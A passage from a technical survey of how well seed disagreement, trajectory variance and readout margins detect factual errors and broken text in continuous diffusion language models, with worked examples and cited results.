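Yu and colleagues' sampler probably produces less disagreement than the model's own probabilities imply. The SDE they derived it from corresponds to η = 1, but they used values from 0.10 for runs of up to 8 passes down to 0.005 for runs of 64. They kept the pull towards the clean prediction at full strength. An ODE, which has no noise, would need only half that pull to match the SDE's spread, so combining the full pull with almost no noise should favor the most probable texts, much as a low temperature does. They acknowledge that the procedure need not be an exact SDE.

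### Settings that widen or narrow the spread

Self-conditioning gives the network its previous clean prediction as an extra input, so it can revise that prediction instead of starting again from the noisy vectors. *Continuous diffusion language models* describes the technique as almost universal in embedding-space models because it improves quality so much. But self-conditioning breaks the assumption, shared by ODE and SDE samplers, that the next step depends only on the current state. The theory that both samplers produce the same variety of outputs therefore doesn't strictly apply to most of these models, even with infinitely small steps.

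Yuan and colleagues found that self-conditioning also makes seeds agree more. In English-to-German translation, it lowered the share of distinct four-word sequences among candidates. An adaptive noise schedule, which sets the noise separately for each token position so that denoising gets harder at an even rate, lowered this share too. Together, the two techniques raised the BLEU score of a single output from 17.50 to 21.96. The outputs of the model with both techniques varied less between seeds, which explains why it gained so little from extra candidates.

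Changing the sampling step widened the spread again without retraining. SeqDiffuSeq's normal step keeps much of the noise already in the vectors and adds a little more. The alternative, which Diffusion-LM uses, discards the old noise and adds the full amount of new noise to the clean prediction. If noise makes up half the variance and the step size β is 0.01, the normal step adds fresh noise with a variance of about 0.01, while the alternative adds 0.5. Using the alternative for a random 5% of the early steps made the candidates more varied. The candidates were worse on average, but the one chosen by minimum Bayes risk could be better.

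Guidance should have the opposite effect and make outputs from different seeds more alike, because it pushes every run towards the same requirement. To make Diffusion-LM follow a requirement, such as a particular sentence structure, Li and colleagues used a classifier that scores how well the noisy vectors meet it. At each denoising step, they moved the vectors three times in a direction that improves both this score and the fluency of the text. They compared the result to sampling at a low temperature, but they did not measure whether guidance made the seeds agree more.

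Runs with different seeds may also disagree because the sampler fails when given too few steps, rather than because the question is difficult. Zheng and colleagues found that DiffuSeq, trained with 2,000 steps, produced mostly meaningless sentences when they reduced the number. In DSL-LLaDA, the default settings add less noise as the number of steps rises, so comparing runs with different numbers of steps also compares different amounts of noise.

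*Continuous diffusion language models* warns that diffusion models are easy to tune towards quality or diversity at sampling time, so one model can look better than another only because they were sampled at different points on this trade-off. Uncertainty scores can differ for the same reason. Suppose a model answers Canberra in 70% of runs and Sydney in 30%, giving a semantic entropy of 0.61. A sampler that favors likely answers might change the shares to 84% and 16%, lowering the entropy to about 0.44. A system that warns users when the entropy is above 0.5 would do so only in the first case.

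Thresholds therefore have to be set for a fixed sampler, including its noise strength, schedule, guidance and number of steps. AUROC is less sensitive to these settings because it stays the same if a change lowers every score but preserves their order. But if the change makes all seeds agree on most questions, those questions all score 0 and can't be ranked against each other.

### Models large enough for factual questions

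Testing whether seed disagreement finds factual errors requires a model that answers a reasonable share of questions correctly. The early embedding-space models are unsuitable. Diffusion-LM has 80 million parameters and was trained on restaurant reviews or five-sentence stories. Yuan et al. and Zheng et al. used the trivia dataset Quasar-T, but trained their models to write the questions instead of answering them. LangFlow and ELF are newer but still small, and they probably store too few facts for a useful test without supporting passages.

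*Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (2026) introduces Sigma, a larger embedding-space model with versions of 3 and 8 billion parameters, and compares it with a matched masked model. That pair would suit a test of seed disagreement because differences in size would not affect the result. The paper also describes two other large continuous models. BitLM, with up to 8 billion parameters, is a left-to-right language model with an added diffusion component that works on bits. TESS 2 adapts the autoregressive Mistral-7B to denoise points on a simplex, the space of probability distributions over the vocabulary. Neither denoises word embeddings, so their results might not apply to Sigma.

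DSL-LLaDA has the advantage of sharing its weights between two kinds of sampler. Yu and colleagues measured its accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500:

| Sampler, with the same weights | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in masks, in blocks of 32 tokens | 57.5% | 9.0% |
| Continuous denoising of all positions | 38.6% | 16.6% |
| Continuous denoising in blocks | 63.5% | 27.8% |

The block sampler finishes a few tokens at a time from left to right and takes 288 network passes on GSM8K and 528 on MATH-500, compared with 64 for the other two samplers. All three produce enough right and wrong answers on GSM8K to calculate an AUROC. In a preliminary test on 100 GSM8K problems, one setting of the block sampler scored between 56% and 66% across runs, which Yu and colleagues describe as high variance. They don't specify what changed between runs. If only the seed changed, at least ten problems must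 have switched between right and wrong.

Results on arithmetic may not carry over to factual recall, and Yu and colleagues did not test DSL-LLaDA on factual questions without a source text. The adaptation seems to have preserved much of LLaDA's knowledge. When 30% of the tokens in Wikipedia passages were masked, DSL-LLaDA restored 67.0% of the masked tokens correctly, and the original LLaDA restored 65.1%. But when Yu and colleagues replaced names and numbers in a text with plausible alternatives, DSL-LLaDA corrected only 3.0% of them in a single pass, compared with 15.1% for the original.

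This reluctance could raise or lower seed disagreement. If chance determines which name appears first and the model then keeps it, different seeds may end with different names, and disagreement would reveal the error. If the same wrong name appears with every seed, the seeds would agree and the error would be missed.

None of these studies measures seed disagreement against correctness in an embedding-space model, so none gives an AUROC or PRR to compare with KLE's results on masked models. Researchers could get these figures by running DSL-LLaDA on TriviaQA with ten seeds for the continuous sampler and ten for mask filling at temperature 1. They would then group the answers by meaning and test how well entropy predicts errors for each sampler. They would need to count garbled outputs separately, because ten differently garbled texts would look like strong disagreement about the answer. With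 the continuous sampler, up to 4% of DSL-LLaDA's summaries and 24% of its creative texts degenerated.

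## Does instability over denoising steps carry over to models that denoise embeddings?

Comparing seeds takes several runs, but an embedding-space model predicts the clean embeddings at every step of a single run. These predictions are vectors, so a program can measure how much they change between steps without converting them to words. The method comes from image diffusion, where such changes identify some kinds of errors well.

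### Samples that fall between the data

In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) define a hallucination as a sample that has practically no chance of occurring in the real data, such as a hand with six fingers. In their simplest experiment, they trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers drawn from three narrow bell curves centered on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. A value of 2.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest center, so it never appears in the training data. But some of the 100 million samples they drew from the model fell in the gaps between the curves.

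They call this *mode interpolation*, where a mode is a region where the data cluster. It became rarer with more training data, more denoising steps, and greater distance between modes. After they moved the third center from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell between the second and third centers than between the first and second.

Near the end of a run, the ideal clean prediction is almost a step function. With modes at 2 and 3, a noisy value just below 2.5 should lead to 2, and one just above it should lead to 3. Neural networks have trouble learning this jump and fit a smooth slope instead, so a value on the slope gets a clean prediction between the two modes. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the network's output with the exact formula, which is known for bell curves, no samples fell between the modes.

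The slope is steep, so a small change in the noisy value moves the clean prediction a long way. Aithal and colleagues therefore measure the *trajectory variance*, the variance of the clean prediction over a chosen window of n steps:

V = (1/n) Σᵢ (x̂ᵢ − x̄)²

Here x̂ᵢ is the clean prediction at step i and x̄ is the average prediction in the window. If the last four predictions are 2.2, 2.7, 2.4 and 2.5, the variance is 0.0325. If they are 2.01, 2.00, 1.99 and 2.00, it is 0.00005. For images, the score is the variance averaged over the pixels.

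| Data | Hallucinations removed | Valid samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Three bell curves on a line | 95% | 98% |
| 25 bell curves in a square grid | 96% | 95% |
| Simple Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Photographs of hands | 80% | 81% |

In Simple Shapes, every training image contains at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, but about 5% of the generated images were hallucinations with two of the same shape. At that rate, 1,000 generated images would include about 50 hallucinations. The filter would remove about 48 of them along with about 48 valid images, so about half of the images it rejects would be valid.

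Simple Shapes is the closest of these experiments to text. Each duplicate square was well drawn and only the combination was impossible, much as a false sentence can consist of well-chosen words. Aithal and colleagues found that the interpolation happened in the network's internal representation, not between pixels, but it could still be identified from the variance.

The window of steps has to suit the data. Aithal and colleagues used the last 15 or 20 steps for the bell curves. For Simple Shapes, they used steps 850 down to 700 out of 1,000, because the images had usually settled by step 700.

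### Later tests of the image result

*Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Sobieski, Tivnan et al., 2026) retested the trajectory variance on 128 generated images of hands, which people labeled as correct or deformed. The variance separated the two groups well, but the researchers chose the window of denoising steps that gave the best results, which inflates the score.

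Sobieski and colleagues' own alternative, local instability, did slightly better. It generates images from 32 slightly altered copies of the initial noise and measures the variance of those images. This is a small-scale version of seed disagreement, and it requires 32 more runs. A third score, the local intrinsic dimension, clearly beat both. It estimates the number of independent directions in which an image could vary under the model. To compute it, they added a little noise to the finished image 32 times and measured how badly the network predicted that noise. The network can't separate noise from image content in these directions, so its error can be used to estimate their number. A deformed hand has too many of them, for example because the number of fingers is not fixed.

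Other work suggests that trajectory variance has limits as a way to detect hallucinations. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation with Diffusion in Multi-Variate Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) applied it to sets of measurements over time. The variance failed to detect "relational" hallucinations, and only a score that combined several errors worked. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) points out that interpolation isn't always a fault, since users sometimes want a blend of attributes that never occurred together in the training data.

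The sampler could also matter. According to *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (2026), a deterministic run can get stuck near the midpoint between two modes, while fresh noise helps a run escape to one of them. A run that stayed exactly at the midpoint would keep predicting the same clean sample, so its variance would be low even though the sample is invalid. Sobieski and colleagues used a deterministic sampler and the variance still worked on images of hands, so this can't be the usual case there. But stability doesn't guarantee a valid sample, even in images.

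### Movement that changes no words

A blend of two modes stays visible in an image, but in text the readout removes it by mapping each vector to a single word. If the last vector in "Australia's capital is …" ends halfway between "Canberra" and "Sydney", the reader sees only one of the two cities, and it may be the right one. A vector can also land exactly on "Sydney", which makes the sentence false even though there was no interpolation. Variance can therefore reveal that a vector shifted between words, but such shifts are less closely tied to error than in images, where the blend itself is the error.

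Vector variance is also an unreliable measure of uncertainty between words. Suppose an embedding has one dimension, with "Canberra" at 0 and "Sydney" at 1, and the readout takes the nearest word, so the boundary is at 0.5.

| Clean prediction | Variance | Words |
|---|---|---|
| moves from 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.0025 | Canberra, then Sydney |
| moves from −1 to −0.2 | 0.16 | Canberra both times |

The variance is 64 times as large for the movement that does not change the word. Whether the word changes depends on the position relative to the boundary, which is described by the *readout margin*, the score of the winning token minus the score of the runner-up. If each word's score is minus the squared distance to its vector, the margin of "Canberra" at position x is (x − 1)² − x² = 1 − 2x. The margin is 0.1 at x = 0.45, where the word is about to change, but 3 at x = −1 and 1.4 at x = −0.2.

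There are thus at least three ways to measure how much a draft changes. One can compute the variance of the vectors, read out the tokens at each step and count flips, as in masked models, or pass each decoded draft through a sentence encoder and measure the change in its output. They can disagree even on short sentences:

| Change between two drafts | Vector variance | Token flips | Change in the sentence encoder |
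|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" moves but stays the nearest word | can be large | 0 | none |
| "Canberra" becomes "Sydney" near the boundary | can be small | 1 | may be small |
| "The capital is Canberra" becomes "Canberra is the capital" | probably large | 4 | probably small |

None of the three separates a change of answer from other changes. A sentence encoder handles rewording best, but for short factual answers, decoding the drafts and grouping them by meaning would make more sense. Any measure that needs words works only if the embeddings can be decoded into usable text before the run ends.

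### Reading the words before the end

Unlike LangFlow, ELF has no token probabilities before the last step, but its decoding mode can be applied to the clean prediction from an earlier step. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (Du and Ma, 2026) does this for a small sample of texts from the smallest ELF model, with 32 denoising steps and the sampler that adds noise. The table compares each of these early decodings with the finished text. The last column gives the 10th percentile of the margin between the token in the finished text and its highest-scoring alternative. A negative value means that the alternative scored higher at that step.

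| Step | Tokens that match the final text | Margin of the final token, 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | −19.4 |
| 20 | 76.2% | −10.4 |
| 24 | 89.5% | 0.76 |
| 31 | 99.96% | 12.57 |

Almost every token changes at some point, so flips in the first steps can't distinguish one text from another. A useful window for measuring flips would have to start later, perhaps around step 20, when a substantial minority of tokens are still changing.

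Amador Díaz López could measure convergence in masked models by counting committed tokens, but ELF doesn't commit tokens before the readout. Du and Ma instead use the step after which a decoded token no longer changes. They also counted a position as settled if the margin reached 8 and stayed there. Rare tokens and numbers were slower to settle. By the end of the run, 94.7% of all positions had settled, compared with 81.4% of rare tokens and 79.8% of numbers. Dates, quantities and unusual names often decide whether a factual answer is right, so an average over all tokens could hide the most relevant changes.

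Decoding every draft takes an extra network pass per step. For a batch of 32 texts and 64 steps, this raised the running time from 25.3 to 45.5 seconds. One run that decodes every draft therefore takes nearly as long as two ordinary runs, but far less time than ten runs with different seeds.

### Cheaper readouts for ELF and AURORA

A simpler readout could reduce this computation. ELF's own decoder passes the whole text through the network again, so a token can depend on its neighbors' vectors. Du and Ma replaced it with an affine map, which multiplies each vector by a matrix and adds a constant to get the token scores. They fitted the map to reproduce the decoder's output on generated texts. On 512 new texts, it produced the same token as the decoder 97.17% of the time.

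They repeated the experiment with AURORA, a latent diffusion model that Liang, Liao and colleagues (2026) introduced in *AURORA-LM*. AURORA denoises the output of its own text encoder one block at a time, from left to right, and a separate decoder turns the result into words. The affine map matched 95.74% of this decoder's choices.

An even simpler method, which needs no fitting, is to look up the nearest entry in T5's ordinary table of token embeddings. Although ELF's vectors depend on context, Du and Ma found that this lookup matched 93.45% of the decoder's choices at the end of the run. Halfway through, it matched only about 61%, and at step 0 almost none. A monitor that used the lookup throughout could therefore count flips caused by the lookup's mistakes. The affine map was fitted to the final vectors, so it would need a separate check before anyone used it on earlier ones.

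On ELF, the affine map is least reliable on the kinds of token that also settle late. In a larger comparison with an overall error rate of 2.1%, it missed 8.7% of numbers, 8.1% of rare tokens and 5.2% of word fragments. It also missed 9.7% of the tokens with the lowest margins under ELF's own decoder, but fewer than 0.5% of those outside the lowest fifth.

All these figures measure agreement with the model's decoder, not correctness. If the right answer is "Canberra" but ELF's decoder outputs "Sydney", the comparison counts the affine map's output of "Canberra" as a miss.

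### Which misses matter?

Low margins mark places where the two readouts tend to disagree, so correcting those tokens first seems natural. Du and Ma tested this by restoring half of the decoder's missed choices in each text, in different orders, so every corrected text agreed with the decoder equally often. They scored the results by average negative log probability per token under GPT-2-Large, a separate language model.

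| Tokens corrected first | ELF, compared with random order | AURORA, compared with random order |
|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens | 0.0096 nats better | 0.0112 nats better |
| Tokens with low margins | 0.0181 nats worse | 0.0129 nats worse |

Correcting numbers first had no clear advantage on either model. All the effects are small, but correcting low-margin tokens first was worse than using a random order on both models, and the result held with a second scoring model. Low-margin corrections probably help less because the decoder scored two tokens almost equally, so replacing one with the other hardly improves the text. On news summaries, correcting high-margin tokens first raised similarity to the reference summaries by 0.16 BERTScore points (on a scale of 0 to 100) compared with a random order.

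A score that finds likely disagreements may therefore be poor at identifying the harmful ones. The experiment can't show how well margins identify factual errors, because GPT-2-Large gives plausible text high scores whether or not it is true. On the summaries, correcting rare tokens first slightly improved similarity to the references, but the results were too uncertain to show whether it improved or reduced consistency with the source article.

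### How far is a token from changing?

How far a vector can move before its token changes depends on both its margin and how strongly the scores respond to movement. Du and Ma use a standard bound. If the winning token has a margin m, and its margin over any rival changes by at most L per unit of distance, then every move shorter than m/L leaves the token unchanged. In the example with two cities, the vector at −0.2 has m = 1.4 and L = 2, which gives a safe distance of 0.7, equal to the distance to the boundary. Multiplying all scores by 10 would raise m to 14 and L to 20, leaving the safe distance the same. Margins from two models, or even two versions of one model, are therefore not directly comparable.

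For a real network, nobody knows L over a whole neighborhood. Du and Ma estimated it from the slope at the current point, then pushed vectors towards the runner-up token and checked which pushes changed the token. Dividing the margin by the slope predicted these changes with an AUROC between 0.81 and 1.00, compared with 0.42 to 0.86 for the margin alone. These AUROCs are for predicting changed tokens, not wrong answers. Much of the improvement came from including the size of each push in the divided score. When the plain margin was also combined with push size, the difference shrank to between 0.004 and 0.075. The estimate offers no guarantee, since 27 of 198 pushes shorter than the estimated safe distance still changed the token.

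The direction in which the vectors move also strongly affects how many tokens change, as in the two-city example. When Du and Ma added random noise as large as the vectors' natural spread to ELF's final vectors, 98.2% of tokens stayed the same. Moving the vectors just as far along the two directions in which generated texts vary most left only 64.0% and 44.1% unchanged. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a review with experiments, makes the related point that small changes in embedding space can cause disproportionately large changes in meaning.

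A token can change even when its own vector stays the same. Du and Ma kept eight vectors per text fixed and partly replaced the others with vectors from another text. ELF's decoder changed 1.1% of the tokens at the eight fixed positions in the smallest model and 2.4% in the next larger one. Vector variance at those positions would have been 0. The affine map is applied to each vector separately, so its output there could not change, and a monitor based on it would have missed all of these token changes.

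### Instability and quality in ELF

If instability carried over from images to text in a simple way, texts whose clean predictions moved more between steps would be worse. Du and Ma's closest test of this uses self-conditioning, in which the network receives its previous prediction as input. At each step, they compared the clean prediction made with that input to the one made without it. The difference measures how much the new prediction depends on the previous one, which is related to how far predictions move between steps but isn't the same.

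In the smallest and medium ELF models, a larger peak difference went with lower perplexity, meaning better text by this measure (rank correlations of −0.42 and −0.25). In the largest model, a larger average difference in the middle of the run went with higher perplexity, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.22 in two sets of samples. The sign of the correlation therefore depends on the model and on how one summarizes the run. Du and Ma suggest that a large difference in the middle of a run may reflect useful revision, with one candidate replacing another before the text settles. If so, an alarm triggered by any large change would flag some of the better texts.

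Margins were more consistently related to quality, provided that the score focused on the tokens with the smallest margins rather than the average. In 128 texts from the smallest model, the self-conditioning measures explained 6% of the variation in log perplexity. Adding the 10th percentile of the final margins raised this to 18%, while adding the average margin made the prediction slightly worse.

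ELF's free text has no reference answers to check it against, and perplexity is a poor substitute for correctness. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (Han, Hu and Liu, 2026) fine-tuned the smallest ELF model on four kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku and the number game Countdown, and used a program to check each answer. It then trained a second network, the critic, to predict from the vectors partway through a run whether the finished answer would be right.

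They used the critic's predictions to train ELF itself, steering its clean predictions towards states the critic rated higher. Accuracy rose on all four puzzles, including from 42.8% to 49.7% on Countdown and from 44.0% to 58.2% on Game24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. These gains strongly suggest that the intermediate vectors contain information about correctness.

But the critic also receives the question and the draft, so it may detect a wrong sum without measuring any instability. It is closer to the trained detectors for masked models than to trajectory variance, and it was trained on the same kind of puzzle it was used on.

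The puzzles would suit a direct test of instability because ELF answered between 43% and 68% of them correctly before the training with the critic, which leaves plenty of right and wrong answers to compare. Researchers could record the clean predictions, compute the vector variance, token flips and margins, and report an AUROC for each. None of the embedding-space studies covered here reports such a figure. Even a good result on puzzles would not show that instability predicts errors in factual recall, where a model can give a false name with high confidence.

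### Schedules and separate clocks

The same change in a clean prediction can give different variances if a sampler spaces its steps differently. Suppose the prediction stays at 0 until a certain noise level and then jumps to 1. If half of the recorded steps come before the jump, the variance is 0.25. If only one in ten does, it is 0.09. Sobieski and colleagues write the trajectory variance as an integral over time, which removes the effect of having more steps in one part of the run. The result still depends on how the time scale maps to noise levels. ELF draws its step times at random, so the variance can also differ by chance between runs.

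Some methods give each token its own noise level. *Token Time Continuous Diffusion for Language Modeling* (2026) does this because certainty about a token can change suddenly as the noise falls. A common word may then be nearly clean at the same step where a number is still mostly noise, so averaging the variance over positions mixes different stages of denoising.

In *Inverse-Confidence Sampling for Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, Rekesh, Rector-Brooks and Liu present a sampler that gives each token, at each step, a share of the denoising inversely proportional to the model's confidence in it. They expected informative parts of the text to emerge early and guide the rest. The method substantially improved text from existing continuous models without retraining, so confidence in individual tokens evidently contains usable information before the end of a run. This result concerns sample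 quality and doesn't show whether the same confidence separates true answers from false ones. Such a sampler also changes what a monitor measures, because low-confidence tokens get more denoising and may settle earlier than they otherwise would.

### When drafts agree because of their history

Self-conditioning can make consecutive predictions similar even when they would otherwise fluctuate. Suppose a network's independent guesses at four steps would be 0, 1, 0 and 1, with a variance of 0.25. If each prediction were instead the average of the new guess and the previous prediction, starting from 0, the sequence would be 0, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.625, with a variance of about 0.06. A real network doesn't simply take an average, but it can learn to rely on its last prediction in a similar way.

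This could hide stable errors in particular. If the network predicts the wrong city early and self-conditioning helps preserve it, the clean prediction barely changes afterwards, so the trajectory variance is low.

Training can also smooth the trajectory. Liang and colleagues trained AURORA to make similar clean predictions at neighboring points of a run so that it would need fewer steps, which directly reduces trajectory variance. A small variance in AURORA may therefore reflect this training as much as certainty about the answer, and a threshold set on a model without such training would not apply.

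### Generators with one or a few steps

Distillation further shortens the part of the run in which tokens change. Du and Ma compared an ELF model with a distilled student that had learned to reproduce its longer runs in fewer steps. With 32 steps, the two had similar perplexities, 23.1 for the teacher and 21.0 for the student. On average, the teacher's tokens reached their final values 86% of the way through the run, and the student's 50% of the way through. A window covering the last quarter of the steps would include many of the teacher's changes but few of the student's.

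With eight steps, the student still produced text of about the same quality, with a perplexity of 21.9, while the teacher's perplexity rose to 89.9. Anyone using eight steps would therefore choose the student, and would have only eight clean predictions to estimate a variance from. With two steps, the variance is the square of half the difference between the two predictions.

A one-step generator makes a single clean prediction, so its trajectory variance and flip count are 0 for every question, as with the one-step answers of masked models. The readout margin and the disagreement between noise seeds can still differ between questions. Each extra seed would need only one more denoising step, so single-run scores would largely lose their main advantage of needing less compute.

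## Do the scores flag false statements or only unsettled ones?

Seed disagreement and changes between drafts both measure how settled an answer is, not whether it is true. Settled and unsettled answers can each be true or false, so there are four possible cases. In this table, a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times and the user sees one of the answers.

| Case | Cities named in ten runs | Displayed answer | Semantic entropy |
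|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and right | Canberra 10 times | Canberra | 0 |
| Stable and wrong | Sydney 10 times | Sydney | 0 |
| Unstable and right | Canberra 7 times, Sydney 3 times | Canberra | 0.61 |
| Unstable and wrong | Canberra 7 times, Sydney 3 times | Sydney | 0.61 |

Semantic entropy separates the stable cases from the unstable ones, but within each group it gives right and wrong answers the same score. When the runs disagree, comparing them with the displayed answer, as CoCoA does, can help tell right answers from wrong ones, but if all ten runs agree, nothing in their texts distinguishes a true answer from a false one. An uncertainty score is therefore useful for finding errors only to the extent that wrong answers are less stable than right ones.

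### How often are errors stable?

Amador Díaz López counted 78 stable errors among the 1,600 combinations of question and masked diffusion model in the study of convergence. In a stable error, the sampler fixes most tokens early, at least 90% of the 20 runs agree, and the most common answer is wrong. These cases make up 4.9% of all combinations and 13.4% of the errors. In 77 of them (98.7%), all 20 runs agreed. Twelve questions produced a stable error in at least two of the four models.

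The early convergence requirement excludes many other repeated errors because long texts can hardly meet it. If 78 cases are 13.4% of the errors, there were about 582 errors in total. Only 256 cases had more than one answer among the 20 runs, so for at least about 326 of the errors (56%), all 20 runs gave the same wrong answer.

This limits the AUROC of any score that uses only the differences between the 20 final answers. In the best case, all 256 cases with disagreement are errors and rank above every right answer. The 326 unanimous errors then tie with the right answers, and a tie counts as half:

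AUROC = 0.44 × 1 + 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.72

The limit is lower if any of the 256 were right, as some probably were. A different sampling temperature would also change it.

Stable answers are still more likely to be right. In a regression with separate baselines for each model and benchmark, an increase of 0.1 in the area under the convergence curve multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.187. An increase of 0.1 in the share of runs that gave the most common answer (two more runs out of 20) multiplied the odds by 1.389. Starting from a 60% chance of a right answer, these increases correspond to chances of 64% and 68%. With both measures in the same regression, the ratios were 1.157 and 1.272, so each measure adds some information that the other lacks.

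### Repeated errors in autoregressive models

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the same problem in autoregressive models. They call an error self-consistent if 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all have the same meaning as the wrong answer at temperature 0. They tested how well several methods separate these errors from right answers, then repeated the test with errors that varied between samples. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over four models and two question sets, TriviaQA and SciQ (science questions).

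| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Token probabilities | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| The model's own rating of its answer | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Detector trained on the model's hidden states | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| The same, plus a second model's hidden states | 0.83 | 0.92 |

In the last two rows, each detector was trained on one set of questions and tested on the other. Semantic entropy does slightly worse than chance on self-consistent errors because the samples vary for some right answers but, by definition, never for these errors.

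A method's AUROC over all errors is the average of its values in the two columns, weighted by how common each kind of error is. For semantic entropy, that average would be 0.80 if a fifth of the errors were self-consistent and 0.67 if half were. A high AUROC may therefore mean only that the test set contained few self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues also compared nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their total.

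Agreement is especially unreliable on hard questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed sets of 50 answers per question from three models in the GPT-4.1 family (2025). When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a graduate-level multiple-choice question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason step by step, it was wrong 28% of the time. Shuffling the options showed that their order caused part of the agreement. This position bias could also produce unanimous errors in masked models on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, which are also multiple-choice tests.

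A model can repeat an error even when it has the knowledge to answer correctly. *HACK* (2025) examined such errors and found that between 9% and 43% came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes examples with both a high answer probability and a low semantic entropy. Many correct answers in *HACK* had low certainty, so a warning based on low certainty would flag them too.

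Token probabilities can still help detect errors when the samples agree. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 95%. Agreement between samples detected errors among these answers with an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen-8B, while the entropy of the token distribution reached 0.69 and 0.73. If masked diffusion models behave the same way, this is a reason to prefer entropy scores such as TRE over comparisons of finished texts. However, Weng and colleagues acknowledge that TRE may be less effective when a model is confident in a wrong answer.

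### Catching repeated errors with another model

If one model always answers "Sydney", a model with different training may still answer "Canberra". Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turned this into a score:

model disagreement = similarity of the model's own answers − similarity to other models' answers

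Suppose a model's answers all name Sydney. Of four other models, one also names Sydney and three name Canberra. If similarity is 1 for the same city and 0 for different ones, the average similarity to the other models' answers is 0.25, so the score is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, although the disagreement among the model's own answers is 0.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested the score on five autoregressive models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Among the 5% of answers with the least disagreement within a model, the models disagreed with each other significantly more when the answer was wrong than when it was right. The difference shrank as a model's own answers became more varied. Adding the two kinds of disagreement together improved error detection without more runs, because they used two answers from each of five models instead of ten from one.

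The method depends on how different the models are. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that slightly perturbed copies of one model would disagree little even when the model is wrong. This objection also applies to the Laplace approximation, and it is consistent with Taparia and colleagues' finding that five similar adapters did no better than chance. A separately trained model is a better check for falsehoods that all nearby weights reproduce.

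*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses a second model to measure how improbable the first model's answer is, without generating another answer. This could work on any finished text, including text from an embedding-space diffusion model, but the second model must have learned the relevant facts. Vazhentsev and colleagues tried a crude version on LLaDA-1.5, a masked model, by measuring the perplexity of its answers under GPT-2. On MMLU, the PRR was only 0.03, compared with 0.46 for the local form of D-CoCoA. Because GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, this result is weak evidence of what a stronger checker could do.

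Two models can also share an error. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5-14B were also self-consistent errors of Llama 3.1 70B, but Ding found that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than chance would predict. Another Qwen model would probably be a poor checker for the masked model Dream, because Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5.

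### Broken text

Some diffusion model errors are breakdowns of the text rather than false statements. *Lost in Diffusion* (Guo and Tan, 2026) describes three kinds of breakdown in the base versions of two masked models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. The percentages are shares of broken outputs and add up to more than 100 because one output can have several faults.

| Failure | Example | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
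|---|---|---|---|
| Premature termination | The text ends after "Sure, I can help you with that." | 18% | 13% |
| Incomplete denoising | The answer consists of the fragment "ers" over and over | 60% | 44% |
| Context intrusion | After naming a mushroom, the text turns to the area of a triangle | 38% | 58% |

Guo and Tan ran all the models at temperature 0, so they did not measure disagreement between seeds. But the mechanisms they describe suggest which failures would show up as instability.

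Context intrusion starts when the sampler commits a common token, such as a number, at a later position, and the model then fills the gap with text that leads up to it. Another seed would probably put a different token there, so comparing whole texts should reveal disagreement. Comparing only the extracted answers would miss the intrusion if every run gives the same answer, such as the name of a mushroom, before changing the subject.

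When denoising is incomplete, often because of a rare name, the model builds on nonsensical tokens in the later part of the text. Different seeds should produce different nonsense, and the first nonsensical tokens should have low probabilities. But once a fragment repeats, the next copy is easy to predict, so the average token probability could indicate high confidence.

Premature termination is the error least likely to show in the scores. The same stock phrase can recur with every seed, and a sum such as TRE stays low because the phrase has so few tokens. Premature termination would be easier to detect when the text breaks off in the middle of garbled words, as in another of Guo and Tan's examples.

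If an evaluation counts broken text as a factual error, a score can do well by detecting broken text. Weng and colleagues illustrate TRE with wrong answers whose entropy rises sharply near the end of the run. One is "Grant Sunab" (the right answer was Vince Cable), and others contain the malformed names "Kykonos" and "ThesmPs". These are good examples of unstable errors, but a fluent wrong name would be a harder test.

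### What counts as an error?

Vazhentsev and colleagues used neural graders for every task except MMLU and GSM8K. They graded the two translation tasks with COMET, which rates translations, and the rest, including TriviaQA, with AlignScore, which rates whether two texts are factually consistent. A clumsy translation can have a low COMET score without stating anything false, so a high mean PRR may partly reflect how well the uncertainty scores rank translations by quality.

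These abilities can differ widely for the same score. For example, one score averages the estimated negative log-likelihood per token over several sampled outputs. On LLaDA-1.5, its PRR was 0.57 for German translation, 0.25 on TriviaQA and −0.03 on MMLU.

Exact matching can mark "the city of Canberra" as wrong if the reference is "Canberra". A model judge avoids this but makes other mistakes. Guo and Tan had Gemini 2.5 Flash label their outputs and compared its labels with the majority vote of three people. The labels matched the vote on 88% of the short factual answers and 84% of the individual claims from long texts.

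Random labeling mistakes make a score look worse than it is. If half the answers are wrong and the judge mislabels 12% of each group regardless of the score, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as

0.5 + (1 − 2 × 0.12) × (0.80 − 0.5) = 0.73

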